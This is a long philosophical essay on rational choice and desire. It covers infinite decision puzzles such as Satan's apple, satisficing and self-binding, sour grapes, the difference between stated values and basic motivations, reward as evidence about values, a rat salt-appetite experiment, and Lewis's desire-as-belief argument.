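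Cowen is right that the probability that something will happen is a poor measure of its feasibility. A person deciding what to do needs the probability that a plan would succeed if she tried it. That probability is close to 100% for the turnip plan and about zero for Fourier's. So expected utility already includes degrees of feasibility when one person is choosing for herself, though it can be hard to say whether her own future reluctance limits what she can do. The measure is less helpful in politics, because the chance that a reform would succeed "if we tried it" depends on how many people "we" includes.

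### When every option is worse than another

Even if a person knows exactly what she can do, there may be no best option. Suppose she can name any whole number and receive that much utility. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, an online essay about this game, assumes that naming a larger number takes no extra time or effort. Then whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and every option has a finite utility, so none of the earlier checks would reveal a problem.

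A bounded utility function doesn't solve this. If naming the number n gave her a utility of 1 − 1/n, a larger number would still always be better, although the differences would soon be too small to matter. A best option is certain to exist if she has only finitely many options, each with a finite utility.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a version of the problem that the philosopher John Pollock gave in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter wine improves forever, whereas most fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad. On any given day, the bottle's owner would do better to wait until the next day to drink it. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

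In real life, a small risk is often enough to ensure that a best option exists. Suppose the wine is worth n after n years, and each year there is a 3% chance that the bottle breaks. The expected utility of planning to wait n years is n × 0.97ⁿ, which is highest at 33 years, when it is about 12. But if the wine started at 1 and doubled in value every year, the expected utility would be 2ⁿ × 0.97ⁿ, or 1.94ⁿ, and waiting another year would always be better despite the risk.

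*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a puzzle in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider piece 1 by itself. If she takes finitely many other pieces, piece 1 gives her more apple without getting her expelled. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and might as well have the extra piece. So she should take piece 1, and by the same argument she should take every piece.

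Suppose first that Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Satan's argument assumes that if taking a piece is better whatever else she takes, then she should take it. This reasoning works when there are finitely many options. If a man's green trousers improve every outfit he could wear, then he should wear them, because some outfit is best and it must include the trousers, since they would improve any outfit without them. Eve has no best set of pieces, so the reasoning fails for her. She can reject Satan's conclusion and take, say, a million pieces.

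Eve's problem is harder if she decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she is sure no decision will influence the later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece and so get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they imagine infinitely many advisers deciding for Eve, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, and whatever they do, Eve is better off with piece 37.

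### Stopping at "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This seems to suit a game that has no best option. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two versions. In absolute-level satisficing, a fixed level counts as good enough. Someone who can't reach it must do as well as he can, and someone already above it need do nothing. In comparative satisficing, he must always achieve a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement open to him.

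The comparative version gives no answer in the number game, because there is no largest improvement to take a percentage of. The absolute version gives an answer only once someone sets the level. The online essay's objection is that taking 999 would be foolish if the only alternative were a million, so it is hard to see why 999 should become acceptable when the game adds even better alternatives. And if the player started with a debt of a million, naming 999 would leave her deep in misery that she could have avoided by naming a larger number.

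One reader suggested that the player might only want a million. According to the essay, utility measures what she wants, so she always wants more of it. This is correct, and a player whose utility stopped rising at a million would have a best option.

Picking a fixed number also leads to odd behaviour. A player who always names 1,000 won't pay 1,001 to play, even though she could pay it and name a million. If she instead adds the price to her number, she will pay any price, and if she adds twice the price, she does better the more she has to pay.

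Satisficing therefore lets people stop, but it can't show that they stopped at the right point. It works best when something outside the game, such as a debt to repay, determines how much is enough.

### Binding oneself in advance

Eve can avoid expulsion if she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. Like someone playing the number game, she still has no best plan, because a plan to take a million and one pieces is better. But committing to any finite number of pieces is better than being expelled.

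A mere resolution to stop isn't enough, because Eve can reconsider after the millionth piece, and the next piece will look as good as the others did. The commitment must also be completely reliable. If she had an independent one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

Nozick describes how people can bind themselves without outside help. Someone who adopts a principle such as "never eat snacks between meals" makes each snack stand for all the others, so that breaking the principle once feels like breaking it for good. If Eve would go on forever after breaking her limit once, then eating piece 1,000,001 would lose her the Garden, so she has a reason to refuse it. Nozick adds that a limit is easier to keep if it is special in some way, because otherwise the person will reach it and see no reason to stop there. A million is therefore a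 better limit for Eve than 1,048,213.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent who comes to ruin because she can't bind herself need not be irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this excuse would have surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. He thinks that leading agents to disaster counts against a decision rule, even if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves.

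Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) point out in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that someone in Eve's position is open to a money pump even though her preferences have no obvious defect. They argue that if no solution to her problem works, money-pump arguments are invalid. A defender of those arguments could reply that Eve gets into trouble only by making infinitely many choices, whereas Gustafsson's professor loses her $20 after at most three offers.

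### Accepting that there is no answer

Arntzenius and colleagues also imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life has an upper limit, she can get as close to that limit as she likes by picking a large enough number. If every extra year is worth as much as the last, there is no limit to approach. They recommend that we stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices. Two years is better than one, three is better than two, and so on.

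They admit that it is puzzling why she would ask for one lifespan rather than another, but they say the puzzle is already familiar from Buridan's ass, which has to pick between two equally good bales of hay. The comparison is only partly right, because the ass loses nothing by picking at random, while a person who picks a lifespan always loses years she could have had.

Still, this seems the most accurate account of such choices. Anyone who insists that some number is high enough to be a rational choice has to explain why the number just below it isn't. A person can accept that there is no right answer and still use a threshold to make herself stop. She can also criticise someone who asks for a single year, because he could easily have chosen something that ranks much higher.

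### Sour grapes

A person who can't have what she wants may also stop wanting it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable, the social theorist Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when they change, without the person intending it, to fit what is feasible. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately change their desires, as Stoics and Buddhists advise.

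In the fable, the fox mistakenly concludes, without evidence, that the grapes are sour, so Hume would blame his judgement and not his desire. But suppose the fox knew the grapes were sweet and lost his taste for sweet things. Hume couldn't call the new taste mistaken, but we could still ask whether it benefits him.

Suppose the grapes were worth 10 to him before his taste changed and are worth 2 now, while some fallen apples are worth 4 either way. While he can't reach the grapes, he eats the apples whichever taste he has, so the change doesn't improve his choice. Now suppose a ladder appears, and the effort of climbing it would take away 3. With his old taste, the grapes would be worth 10 − 3 = 7, so he would climb. With his new taste, they are worth 2 − 3 = −1, so he stays with the apples and gets 4 instead of the 7 he would have got by his old taste.

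The fox gains relief from longing for the grapes. Hubin's version of Hume's view allows for this, because it says people can have reason to get rid of a desire that interferes with their other desires. If thinking about her youth makes the sixty-year-old miserable, she has a good reason to try to care less about it. But she may not have to change her preferences, because she can stop buying creams that promise to make her young and still think it would be nice to be twenty.

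Elster suggests some ways to recognise sour grapes. People who deliberately shape their own characters tend to value what they have more highly, while people with sour grapes think less of what they can't have. Another sign is whether the preference would reverse once the person had a choice. A man who moves from the country to the city and learns to enjoy it may still prefer the city when he is free to return. If he would go back to his old preference as soon as he could leave, he probably came to like the city because he had no alternative. These signs aren't conclusive, because someone who fails to reach a goal can learn in the process that it wasn't worth having.

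The question is more serious when other people have power over the agent. Cíntora complains that Laudan's theory would count a resigned slave as rational and Spartacus as irrational. A slave who no longer wants freedom may have consistent preferences and get most of what he wants. Amartya Sen has warned against judging how well people live by whether their desires are satisfied, because people who have long been deprived may have learned to want very little.

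A slave who stops wanting freedom may miss a chance to escape, such as a night when the door is unlocked. The woman who stops wishing to be twenty almost certainly misses no such chance, because she has overwhelming evidence that nobody could ever make her young again. Before giving up a want, a person should therefore check how good her evidence is that it is out of reach, whether she could get part of it, and whether someone is keeping it from her.

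## Telling stated values from basic motivations

A man's friend is ill. He says he wants to do some shopping for her and leave it at her door, which he could easily do, but he spends the evening on the sofa. The checks described so far would not reveal a problem. The problem is that people use "want" both for what they think is worth doing and for what moves them to act.

A stated value is one that a person affirms as a proposition. A basic motivation is a drive or basic desire, such as hunger or fear, that moves a person to act and that nobody can switch on or off at will.

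| | Stated value | Basic motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | In what the person says | In what the person feels and does |
| Effect of argument | The person may give it up if the reasons for it turn out to be bad | It usually persists |
| Effect of a decision | The person can adopt or drop it after thinking it over | The person can change it only indirectly |

These marks are rough. People can put hunger into words, and many feel strongly about justice. People can revise their stated values only by examining their reasons and changing their minds, since nobody can come to think cruelty good just by deciding to. People can also cultivate a taste or try to get rid of one. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, compares this to jumping from an airplane, because someone can decide to jump but what follows no longer depends on the decision.

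Suppose we measure the man's two options in both ways.

| | Shopping for his friend | Staying on the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| How worthwhile he thinks it is | 10 | 4 |
| How strongly it moves him | 3 | 6 |

The man failed to maximise his utility function if it records what he endorses (the top row), but he maximised it by staying at home if it records what moves him (the bottom row). Schwarz takes a utility function to record what moves a person, so the man's belief that he ought to help counts only as far as it influences him. This may be why shopping gets a 3 and not a 1.

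Each row is consistent by itself, but averaging them would not reveal what he really wants, because each scale has its own unit. Shopping averages 6.5 and the sofa 5. If we multiply the bottom row by ten, which changes nothing about his motives, shopping averages 20 and the sofa 32.

### Wanting to want

Many people in the man's position would say they want to want to help. Frankfurt (1971) built a theory on this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain desire. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better. The doctor wants to desire the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might even make sure he can't.

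People who want to want something usually hope that the desire will move them to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act that person's will, and he calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. His unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants to abstain. The addict has a second-order volition for the desire to abstain to be his will, and he struggles against the craving, but he always gives in. Because he has sided with the desire to abstain, he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his own desire.

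Another addict may have the same two conflicting desires but not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls anyone like this a wanton, and he counts animals and very young children as wantons too. A wanton addict can be good at working out how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it.

Second-order volitions can be a poor match for a person's stated values. People are normally prepared to defend the values they state, but Frankfurt says that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously, without any serious thought about what is at stake.

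Watson has a more general objection. The addict's wish for abstinence to win is itself a desire, so it only adds a third competing desire to his craving and his desire to abstain. Watson asks why it should have any special authority. The addict might not care whether it wins, and then he would be a wanton about his second-order desires.

Frankfurt had anticipated that people could go on forming desires about their desires without end. He thought a person could stop without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one desire. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work doesn't need to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson replies that stopping there is arbitrary unless this commitment has some authority of its own. If it does, the commitment explains why the desire is the person's own, and the higher-order desire is unnecessary.

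Watson also thinks Frankfurt gets the order of deliberation wrong. The man with the sick friend asks whether to go shopping, not which of his desires he wants to act on. If he concludes that he should go, his reasons for going are also reasons to want to act on his desire to go. On this view, second-order volitions usually result from valuing something. This seems right for most everyday decisions, though an addict who has failed many times may well begin by thinking about his desires. The philosopher David Lewis identified valuing with a second-order desire, even though he also proved a theorem against equating desire with belief about what is good.

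### Watson's account of valuing

Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in a calm moment and without deceiving themselves, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values and the person's beliefs together produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. The person's motives can differ from the considerations behind those judgements.

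People sometimes desire things that they don't value at all. Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. By contrast, the woman deciding whether to hang a painting saw something good about both the painting and the bare wall.

A desire that someone doesn't value can also last for years. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and compares him with a man who chooses celibacy because he thinks it will make his life more fulfilling. The second man thinks he is giving up something good for something better, while the first thinks he loses nothing by abstaining.

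Watson doesn't think values and appetites are always opposed. Many people value eating partly because they get hungry. They also value the hunger itself, and would be sorry if tasteless capsules provided all their nourishment and they never felt hungry again.

A motivation can also sound like a value. A man raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it, even though he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson classes this aversion with the appetites because it doesn't depend on the man's present judgement. The man might even say "divorce is wicked" out of habit, so the words alone don't prove that he holds the value.

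Watson accepts that valuing something involves being inclined to pursue it when the occasion arises. If the man on the sofa has never felt inclined to help any sick friend, we should doubt that he values doing so.

Watson's challenge to Frankfurt also applies to his own view, which must explain why a person's judgements should have more authority than the person's desires. Someone might feel as distant from the principles he recites as the addict feels from his craving. Watson answers that people can reject some of their values only on the basis of others, and that someone who rejected all of them would have no standpoint left to judge from. This shows that anyone who evaluates anything needs some values, but not that a particular principle is really the person's own. To establish that, we would have to know how the principle holds up when he examines it.

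### Yearning as a measure of values

Watson looks for values in what people would say on reflection, while John Wentworth, who studies the foundations of agency, looks at what they feel. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth (2025) proposes that the yearning people feel when they imagine something roughly measures how much they value it. His own examples include a great night of dancing, watching the city from his balcony, and a mathematical theory of how minds work inside. In his view, the values are the things that trigger the yearning, not the yearning itself.

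Wentworth uses "goodness" to mean whatever people tell each other they should value. Children learn from parents and teachers that it is good to share, not to steal and not to pick their noses. Some of these rules help people trust each other, while others seem designed to make children easier to manage. He thinks it is rather silly to tell people what to yearn for, because they have little control over it. For example, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality usually remains attracted to men but may feel ashamed or hide his feelings.

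Wentworth doesn't recommend acting on every yearning. He imagines Albert, who ignores everything he has learned about goodness and ends up friendless, broke, ill or in prison. Much of conventional goodness helps people get what they value in the long run, so Wentworth advises checking which parts are useful before discarding the rest.

In the discussion that followed, Steven Byrnes, who writes about motivation and the brain, said that what Wentworth calls values are closer to what most people call desires. He also pointed out that people absorb many of these desires from others. His example was a twelve-year-old girl who thinks a crop top with giant sweatpants looks wonderful. She got the idea from older teenagers and celebrities, but her enthusiasm is real, and she would be insulted if told she was only copying them. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes.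 She learned both ideas from others, but only the one about clothes became a desire.

Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if it excites her by itself. If the prospect of being liked is what excites her, then being liked is the value. He therefore accepts that people can acquire genuine values from their culture. The reply is sensible, but it means that his two categories overlap, because he defines values by how they feel and goodness by where it comes from, and a single want can meet both definitions.

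Another reader sincerely believed that one should help sick friends, but felt mostly annoyance and no yearning when imagining doing the shopping and driving it over. The reader thought Wentworth was confusing "What do you value?" with "What are your values?", the second of which is about ethical principles. One might defend Wentworth by distinguishing the errand from its result. He says that when he imagines his theory of minds, he first feels slightly reluctant, because he has tried to build one and failed, and that he feels the yearning only when he imagines it finished. Perhaps the reader would similarly feel something when imagining the friend well again.

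But that defence doesn't cover someone who feels nothing about the result either and goes anyway. Yearning is an unreliable measure even of what motivates people. One reader cares a great deal about having a room to sleep in but feels almost nothing when thinking about it. Another noted that a new relationship excites people more than one of ten years that matters far more to them. Frankfurt had already pointed out that a person can want to do something without feeling anything about it.

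A third objection concerns a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and whose parents taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth's view seems to imply that the sadist should follow their teaching only as far as it serves his own values, and perhaps only as far as it lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth replied that the sadist would still have practical reasons to stop, such as keeping his friends. He added that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it, and that people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be universally correct. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he would try to stop someone who wanted to hurt others, but accepted that one cannot argue against that person's utility function.

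This is consistent, because what moves a sadist is a separate question from what other people should let him do. But it leaves out the sadist who condemns his own pleasure. Watson could say that such a person desires the torture without valuing it. Wentworth counts the condemnation among the sadist's values only if there is real feeling behind it.

One reader made a similar point by comparing a heroin addict with a gay man in a hostile society. Both yearn for something that the people around them condemn, and both may hate themselves for it. The reader thought the addict is right about what he wants to want and the gay man is wrong, and that Wentworth has no way to express the difference. Wentworth's remarks about heroin don't provide one. He says heroin can overwrite people's values, and that people have good reason to avoid this beforehand but, from their own point of view, no particular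 reason to undo it afterwards. This doesn't fit the unwilling addict, who sees reason to undo it and spends his life trying.

### Reward as evidence about values

An earlier proposal gives people more room to question their feelings. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) begin with people who try something, are disappointed, and say they only thought they wanted it. These people treat their values as something they can be wrong about. Facts about the world don't seem to settle what anyone should value, but Wentworth and Lorell argue that reward, meaning the brain's signals of enjoyment, disgust and so on, is evidence for beliefs about one's values.

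They illustrate this with someone who eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. On hearing that escamoles are ant larvae, the person feels disgusted and lowers their estimate. They raise it again on hearing that escamoles are healthy, because of a belief about health rather than a new feeling. Finally, the person reflects that putting any insect in their mouth would disgust them, so this disgust is weak evidence of what they value, and they partly ignore it.

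That last step follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the diner initially thinks there is a 30% chance that eating larvae conflicts with their values. If they would feel disgust 90% of the time when there is a conflict and 10% of the time when there isn't, feeling disgust raises that estimate to 79%. But if they know that insects disgust them automatically, so that they would feel disgust 99% of the time with a conflict and 90% without one, feeling disgust raises the estimate only to 32%.

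On this view, a stated value is a hypothesis about what a person values, which later experience may support or undermine. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell define a person's values as whatever consistent pattern best accounts for their rewards, though they admit that there may be no such pattern. If someone's rewards change for a long time, as they may with ageing or pregnancy, the person's values have changed. If someone who thought they wanted power finds that they can't bear to crush people to get it, and would always have felt this way, they have only learned something about their values. A drug rush changes someone's rewards without changing their values, just as a fault that turns half a television screen blue doesn't change the colour of the object shown.

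Byrnes objected that not everyone sees the rush as a fault. Some people say they love a drug, while others say it is hijacking their reward system. He thinks the difference is whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing it, and that this may depend on social pressures. If he is right, people who dismiss a feeling as unreliable may be repeating what their friends think of it.

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) reaches a similar view by asking what reinforcement learning theory implies about people. In standard versions of the theory, an agent both learns from reward and tries to get it. If people were like this, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced rewards. He argues that reward signals teach us about something else, which he calls basic value, much as signals from the retina teach us how far away things are. On his account, someone who presses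 the button is creating an illusion of basic value for themselves.

De Font-Reaulx also describes when this kind of learning fails. If an agent really wants to eat healthily but its reward signal responds to sugar, more experience won't correct the mistake. This matters for Wentworth and Lorell's view as well, because an addict who suspects that the drug is misleading him needs grounds for thinking so. If every reward favours the drug, he has to look for those grounds elsewhere, such as in his stated values.

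### Wanting something that was always disgusting

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats can come to want something they have never enjoyed. They taught rats that whenever a particular metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, a tube would squirt salty water into their mouths. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing.

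After at least 50 of these pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them two drugs that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt, a condition they had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared again, at first without any liquid, so the rats could not have learned by tasting it that salt now tasted good.

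The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They had hardly touched it before, but now pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. A change this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001), even with only about a dozen rats in the main comparisons. The rats hadn't just become more excitable, because their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase and they still ignored the third lever.

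Later that day, the rats tasted the salty water again. They licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, both signs of enjoyment in rats, about 40 times as much as on any earlier day. Given free access to a milder salt solution, they drank 20.67 ml instead of the usual 2.67 ml. Five days after the test, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever partly repelled them again, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since.

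So the rats' motivation came from combining what they had learned about the lever with the present state of their bodies. It didn't come from having liked the salt in the past, because they never had. Robinson and Berridge mention that earlier training with the sugar lever may have helped make a metal lever attractive to the rats, but this can't explain why they ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

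Over 80% of the rats also showed signs of enjoyment when they saw the salt lever, before they had tasted anything, so the experiment doesn't show that they wanted something they didn't expect to like. Evidence that wanting and liking can separate comes from other research. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Terry Robinson (2016) report that different brain circuits produce the two, and argue that addiction consists mainly of greatly amplified wanting. If so, the unwilling addict may crave a drug that he neither values nor much enjoys.

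In the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, one reader preferred to say that the rats' values hadn't changed, because they had always valued a healthy balance of salt. Wentworth and Lorell can agree, provided that this explains the rats' rewards better than a change in values does. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models salt appetite this way, as a drive that grows as the body moves away from its ideal state.

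A single utility function can produce both reactions. Suppose a rat's ideal salt level is 10, its discomfort is the square of its distance from 10, and a mouthful of salty water raises its level by 4. At a level of 10, the mouthful raises its discomfort from 0 to 16. At a level of 4, it lowers its discomfort from 36 to 4. The rat avoids salt in the first state and seeks it in the second, but its basic desire stays the same. An observer who ignored the rat's salt level would think its preferences had reversed.

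How the brain does this is less certain. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found much more activity in several reward-related areas when the lever appeared during the salt shortage. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, a marker of activity rose by 1,700%. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt, although people often attribute this kind of wanting to dopamine.

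Rats don't state values, so the experiment can't show a conflict between values and motivations. It does suggest that people's stated values and past pleasures aren't enough to predict what will motivate them when their bodies change. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes the urges that cues trigger from ordinary wanting, which depends on memories and expectations that people can put into words. The two usually occur together, but not always.

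### Values in the way people divide their options

Some values may be hard to find in what a person says or feels. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish home. Masha says she values a secular life, and her feelings and choices are consistent with this. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of days as ending at sunset. If she asked herself instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat something different. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and in one sense still holds some of her old values.

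How people divide their options can greatly affect what they choose. In Aronowitz's example, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He knows that coated windows are much safer for birds, but he considers only whether to buy single or double panes. Suppose the windows have the following values for him.

| | Coated | Uncoated |
|---|---|---|
| Double-pane | 10 | 2 |
| Single-pane | 9 | 1 |

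If the shop is equally likely to send coated or uncoated windows, double panes have an expected value of 6 and single panes 5, so he orders double panes. If he had asked for coated windows, the expected value would have been 9.5, even with the choice of panes left to chance. His utility function is the same in both cases. If he had unlimited time, he could compare all four kinds of window. Aronowitz accepts that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents, but real people have to leave most distinctions out.

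The way Hamza divides his options may be more than a mistake about how to get what he values. Aronowitz argues that people's divisions come from their past, their culture and general habits of perception as well as from their goals. She cites a study in which French speakers were more likely than German speakers to see a new event when someone in a film changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe movement. In an artificial agent built to solve mazes, by contrast, the designer can choose divisions that merely reflect the goal.

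That study supports her claim that not all of people's divisions come from their current values. But it suggests that a division needn't express any value, since nobody would conclude that French speakers care more about people turning corners. Masha's question is better evidence of a value, because it comes from a rule she once believed in and still affects what she eats. Even so, if she feels no reluctance to eat a cheeseburger someone offers her, "habit" seems a better description than "value".

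Aronowitz's view also bears on what people should do about a mismatch. If only explicit values count, Hamza should start thinking about coatings. Aronowitz thinks he could instead decide that he cares less about birds than he says. She also describes Zaid, who had no interest in birds but picked up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. She thinks the habit gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will find this intuitive. The claim is more convincing if the habit has taught him something about birds that he thinks matters.

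### Finding out what an "I want" expresses

Suppose a woman says, "I want to study medicine." She can use the following steps to find out whether this expresses a stated value, a basic motivation or both.

1. Ask what she wants it for, and keep asking until she reaches something that she wants for its own sake. If she wants to study medicine only to please her father, she should examine that wish instead.
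2. In a calm moment, ask whether she would defend it as worth pursuing, and why. Ask again on another day, when she is in a different mood. If she finds that her reasons were bad, see whether the want goes away.
3. Suppose that her inclination to study medicine disappeared overnight. If she thinks that she would still have good reason to do it, she values it. If she would be glad to be rid of the inclination, it is a motivation that she doesn't value. She might also be sorry to lose the inclination itself, as people would be sorry never to feel hungry again.
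4. Imagine already being a doctor, leaving out the years of study. Then imagine that nobody else will ever know. If this removes the appeal, what moves her is probably other people's admiration.
5. Look at what she does when nobody is asking. Someone who reads about diseases for fun is probably drawn to medicine, whatever she says about it.

If she defends studying medicine but feels no pull towards it and never acts on it, she is like the man on the sofa. If she feels the pull but sees nothing good in studying medicine, she is like the squash player. Many wants pass both kinds of test, and for these it makes little difference which way she reads her utility function.

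Each step can mislead. A calm moment protects her from passing urges that distort her judgement, but not from lessons she has never questioned. A gay man who grew up believing that his attraction to men is sinful may condemn it calmly and sincerely for years. The second step would record this condemnation as one of his values. That is correct in the sense that he affirms it, but the step can't show whether he would still affirm it after examining the reasons he was given.

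Imagining the result can create an urge as well as measure one, because vividly imagining something associated with a reward can trigger a sudden urge to pursue that reward (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008, *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*). A lack of feeling may only mean that she already has what she wants and doesn't expect to lose it. Her behaviour can also mislead, because someone who works two jobs has no time to read about diseases for fun.

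The way she puts the question also matters. If she asks only whether to study medicine or law, she may never notice that she would rather be a gardener. People also can't always predict what will motivate them in a state they have never been in. Before the drugs took effect, nothing in the rats' behaviour suggested that they would approach the salt lever. So she should also ask herself these questions when she is tired, hungry or ill, and see which answers change.

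## Whether desire can match belief about what is good

The man who thinks he should shop for his sick friend but stays on the sofa would have no conflict if he wanted things exactly as much as he believed them good. The philosopher Graham Oddie suggests that an ideal agent's desires would match its beliefs in this way. David Lewis tried to prove in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that no rational person's desires could always do so, and he tried again with a simpler argument in *Desire as belief II* (1996). Besides the assumption that desire matches belief, his proof needs little more than Jeffrey's averaging rule and the usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence. If the proof works, it limits how closely anyone's desires can follow their stated values.

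### The thesis

Lewis's desire-as-belief thesis is

U(A) = Cr(A°)

A can be any proposition, such as "John comes to the party". U(A) is its utility, or how much the agent wants A to be true. A°, which Lewis pronounced "A-halo", is the proposition that it would be good if A were true, and Cr(A°) is the agent's credence in A°. Credences run from 0 to 1, so Lewis puts utilities on the same scale. If a host is 60% confident that it would be good for John to come, the thesis implies that she wants him to come to degree 0.6. The thesis covers every proposition and every rational agent, and it must still hold as the agent learns.

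Lewis counts anything that moves a person as a desire, including what Hume called calm passions. The thesis also doesn't depend on a particular view of ethics. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) note in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, A° could mean that A is objectively good, or only that A would satisfy the agent's considered desires. Even people who think only what someone wants is good might expect a rational person to want things to the extent that she believes they will satisfy her. Lewis's proof would also rule out this link between desire and belief.

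The proof applies so widely that Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, suspects a mistake. People who deliberate work out which option is best and then want to take it. An egoist and a decision theorist mean different things by "best", but both expect someone who believes an option is best to want it. If no belief could rationally require a desire, nobody could follow any theory of rationality by thinking about what it recommends. That is a good reason to examine the proof closely, although the mistake might be only in Lewis's exact formula.

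### Lewis's proof

Lewis assumes that learning A doesn't change how much an agent values A, an assumption philosophers call invariance. Jeffrey's rule calculates U(A) by weighting the utility of each way A could come true by the agent's credence in it given A. Learning A doesn't change those credences, so U(A) stays the same as long as the utilities of complete outcomes do.

1. Before the agent learns A, her U(A) equals her Cr(A°), by the thesis.
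2. After she learns A, her new U(A) equals her new Cr(A°), by the thesis again.
3. Her new Cr(A°) is her old Cr(A° given A), by the usual rule for learning.
4. Her new U(A) equals her old U(A), by invariance.
5. So Cr(A° given A) = Cr(A°).

Step 5 means that nothing can be evidence for or against its own goodness. Piller finds this implausible. Suppose John goes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and a party is always a success when he is in a good mood. His arrival is then evidence that it is good that he came.

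Some agents may satisfy step 5 by luck, but they can stop satisfying it after ordinary learning. Suppose the host thinks there is a 50% chance that John will come and a 60% chance that it would be good if he did, and treats these as independent. A friend whose word she trusts completely then remarks, "If John isn't coming, that's a pity." Of the four possibilities, this rules out only the one in which John isn't coming and it wouldn't be good if he did.

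| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| He comes, and this is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| He comes, and this isn't good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| He stays away, but coming would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| He stays away, and coming wouldn't be good | 0.20 | 0 |

The other three possibilities keep their proportions, so she divides each by 0.8. Her credence that it would be good for John to come rises from 0.6 to 0.75. But her credence that it would be good, given that he comes, is still 0.6 (0.375 ÷ 0.625), so the equation in step 5 no longer holds.

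Her desire doesn't rise with her belief either. The remark ruled out none of the ways John might come, so by Jeffrey's rule his coming still has a utility of 0.6. She is now 75% confident that it would be good but wants it only to degree 0.6. She could have kept the two equal only by responding to the remark differently than the usual rule requires.

The argument fails if she was already certain that one of the four possibilities was false, but a thesis that held only in such cases would be of little interest. Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi stated a related result in the title of their 1995 paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

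Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that people can learn every proposition on its own. Perhaps nobody could learn such a mixture of fact and value without also changing their other views about what is good. The host, for instance, might take the remark as a hint about John's mood. This may be right, but a defender of the thesis would then have to say which propositions people can learn, and give a reason for the list other than that it saves the thesis.

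### When an event is a sign of its own goodness

In a story from Lewis's first paper, Frederic knows that Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, and then learns that Stanley isn't one. Frederic now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry, because they will probably find out. He also thinks their anger would be better deserved, so he wants it more. The thesis implies that no piece of news can make him both expect their anger more and want it more.

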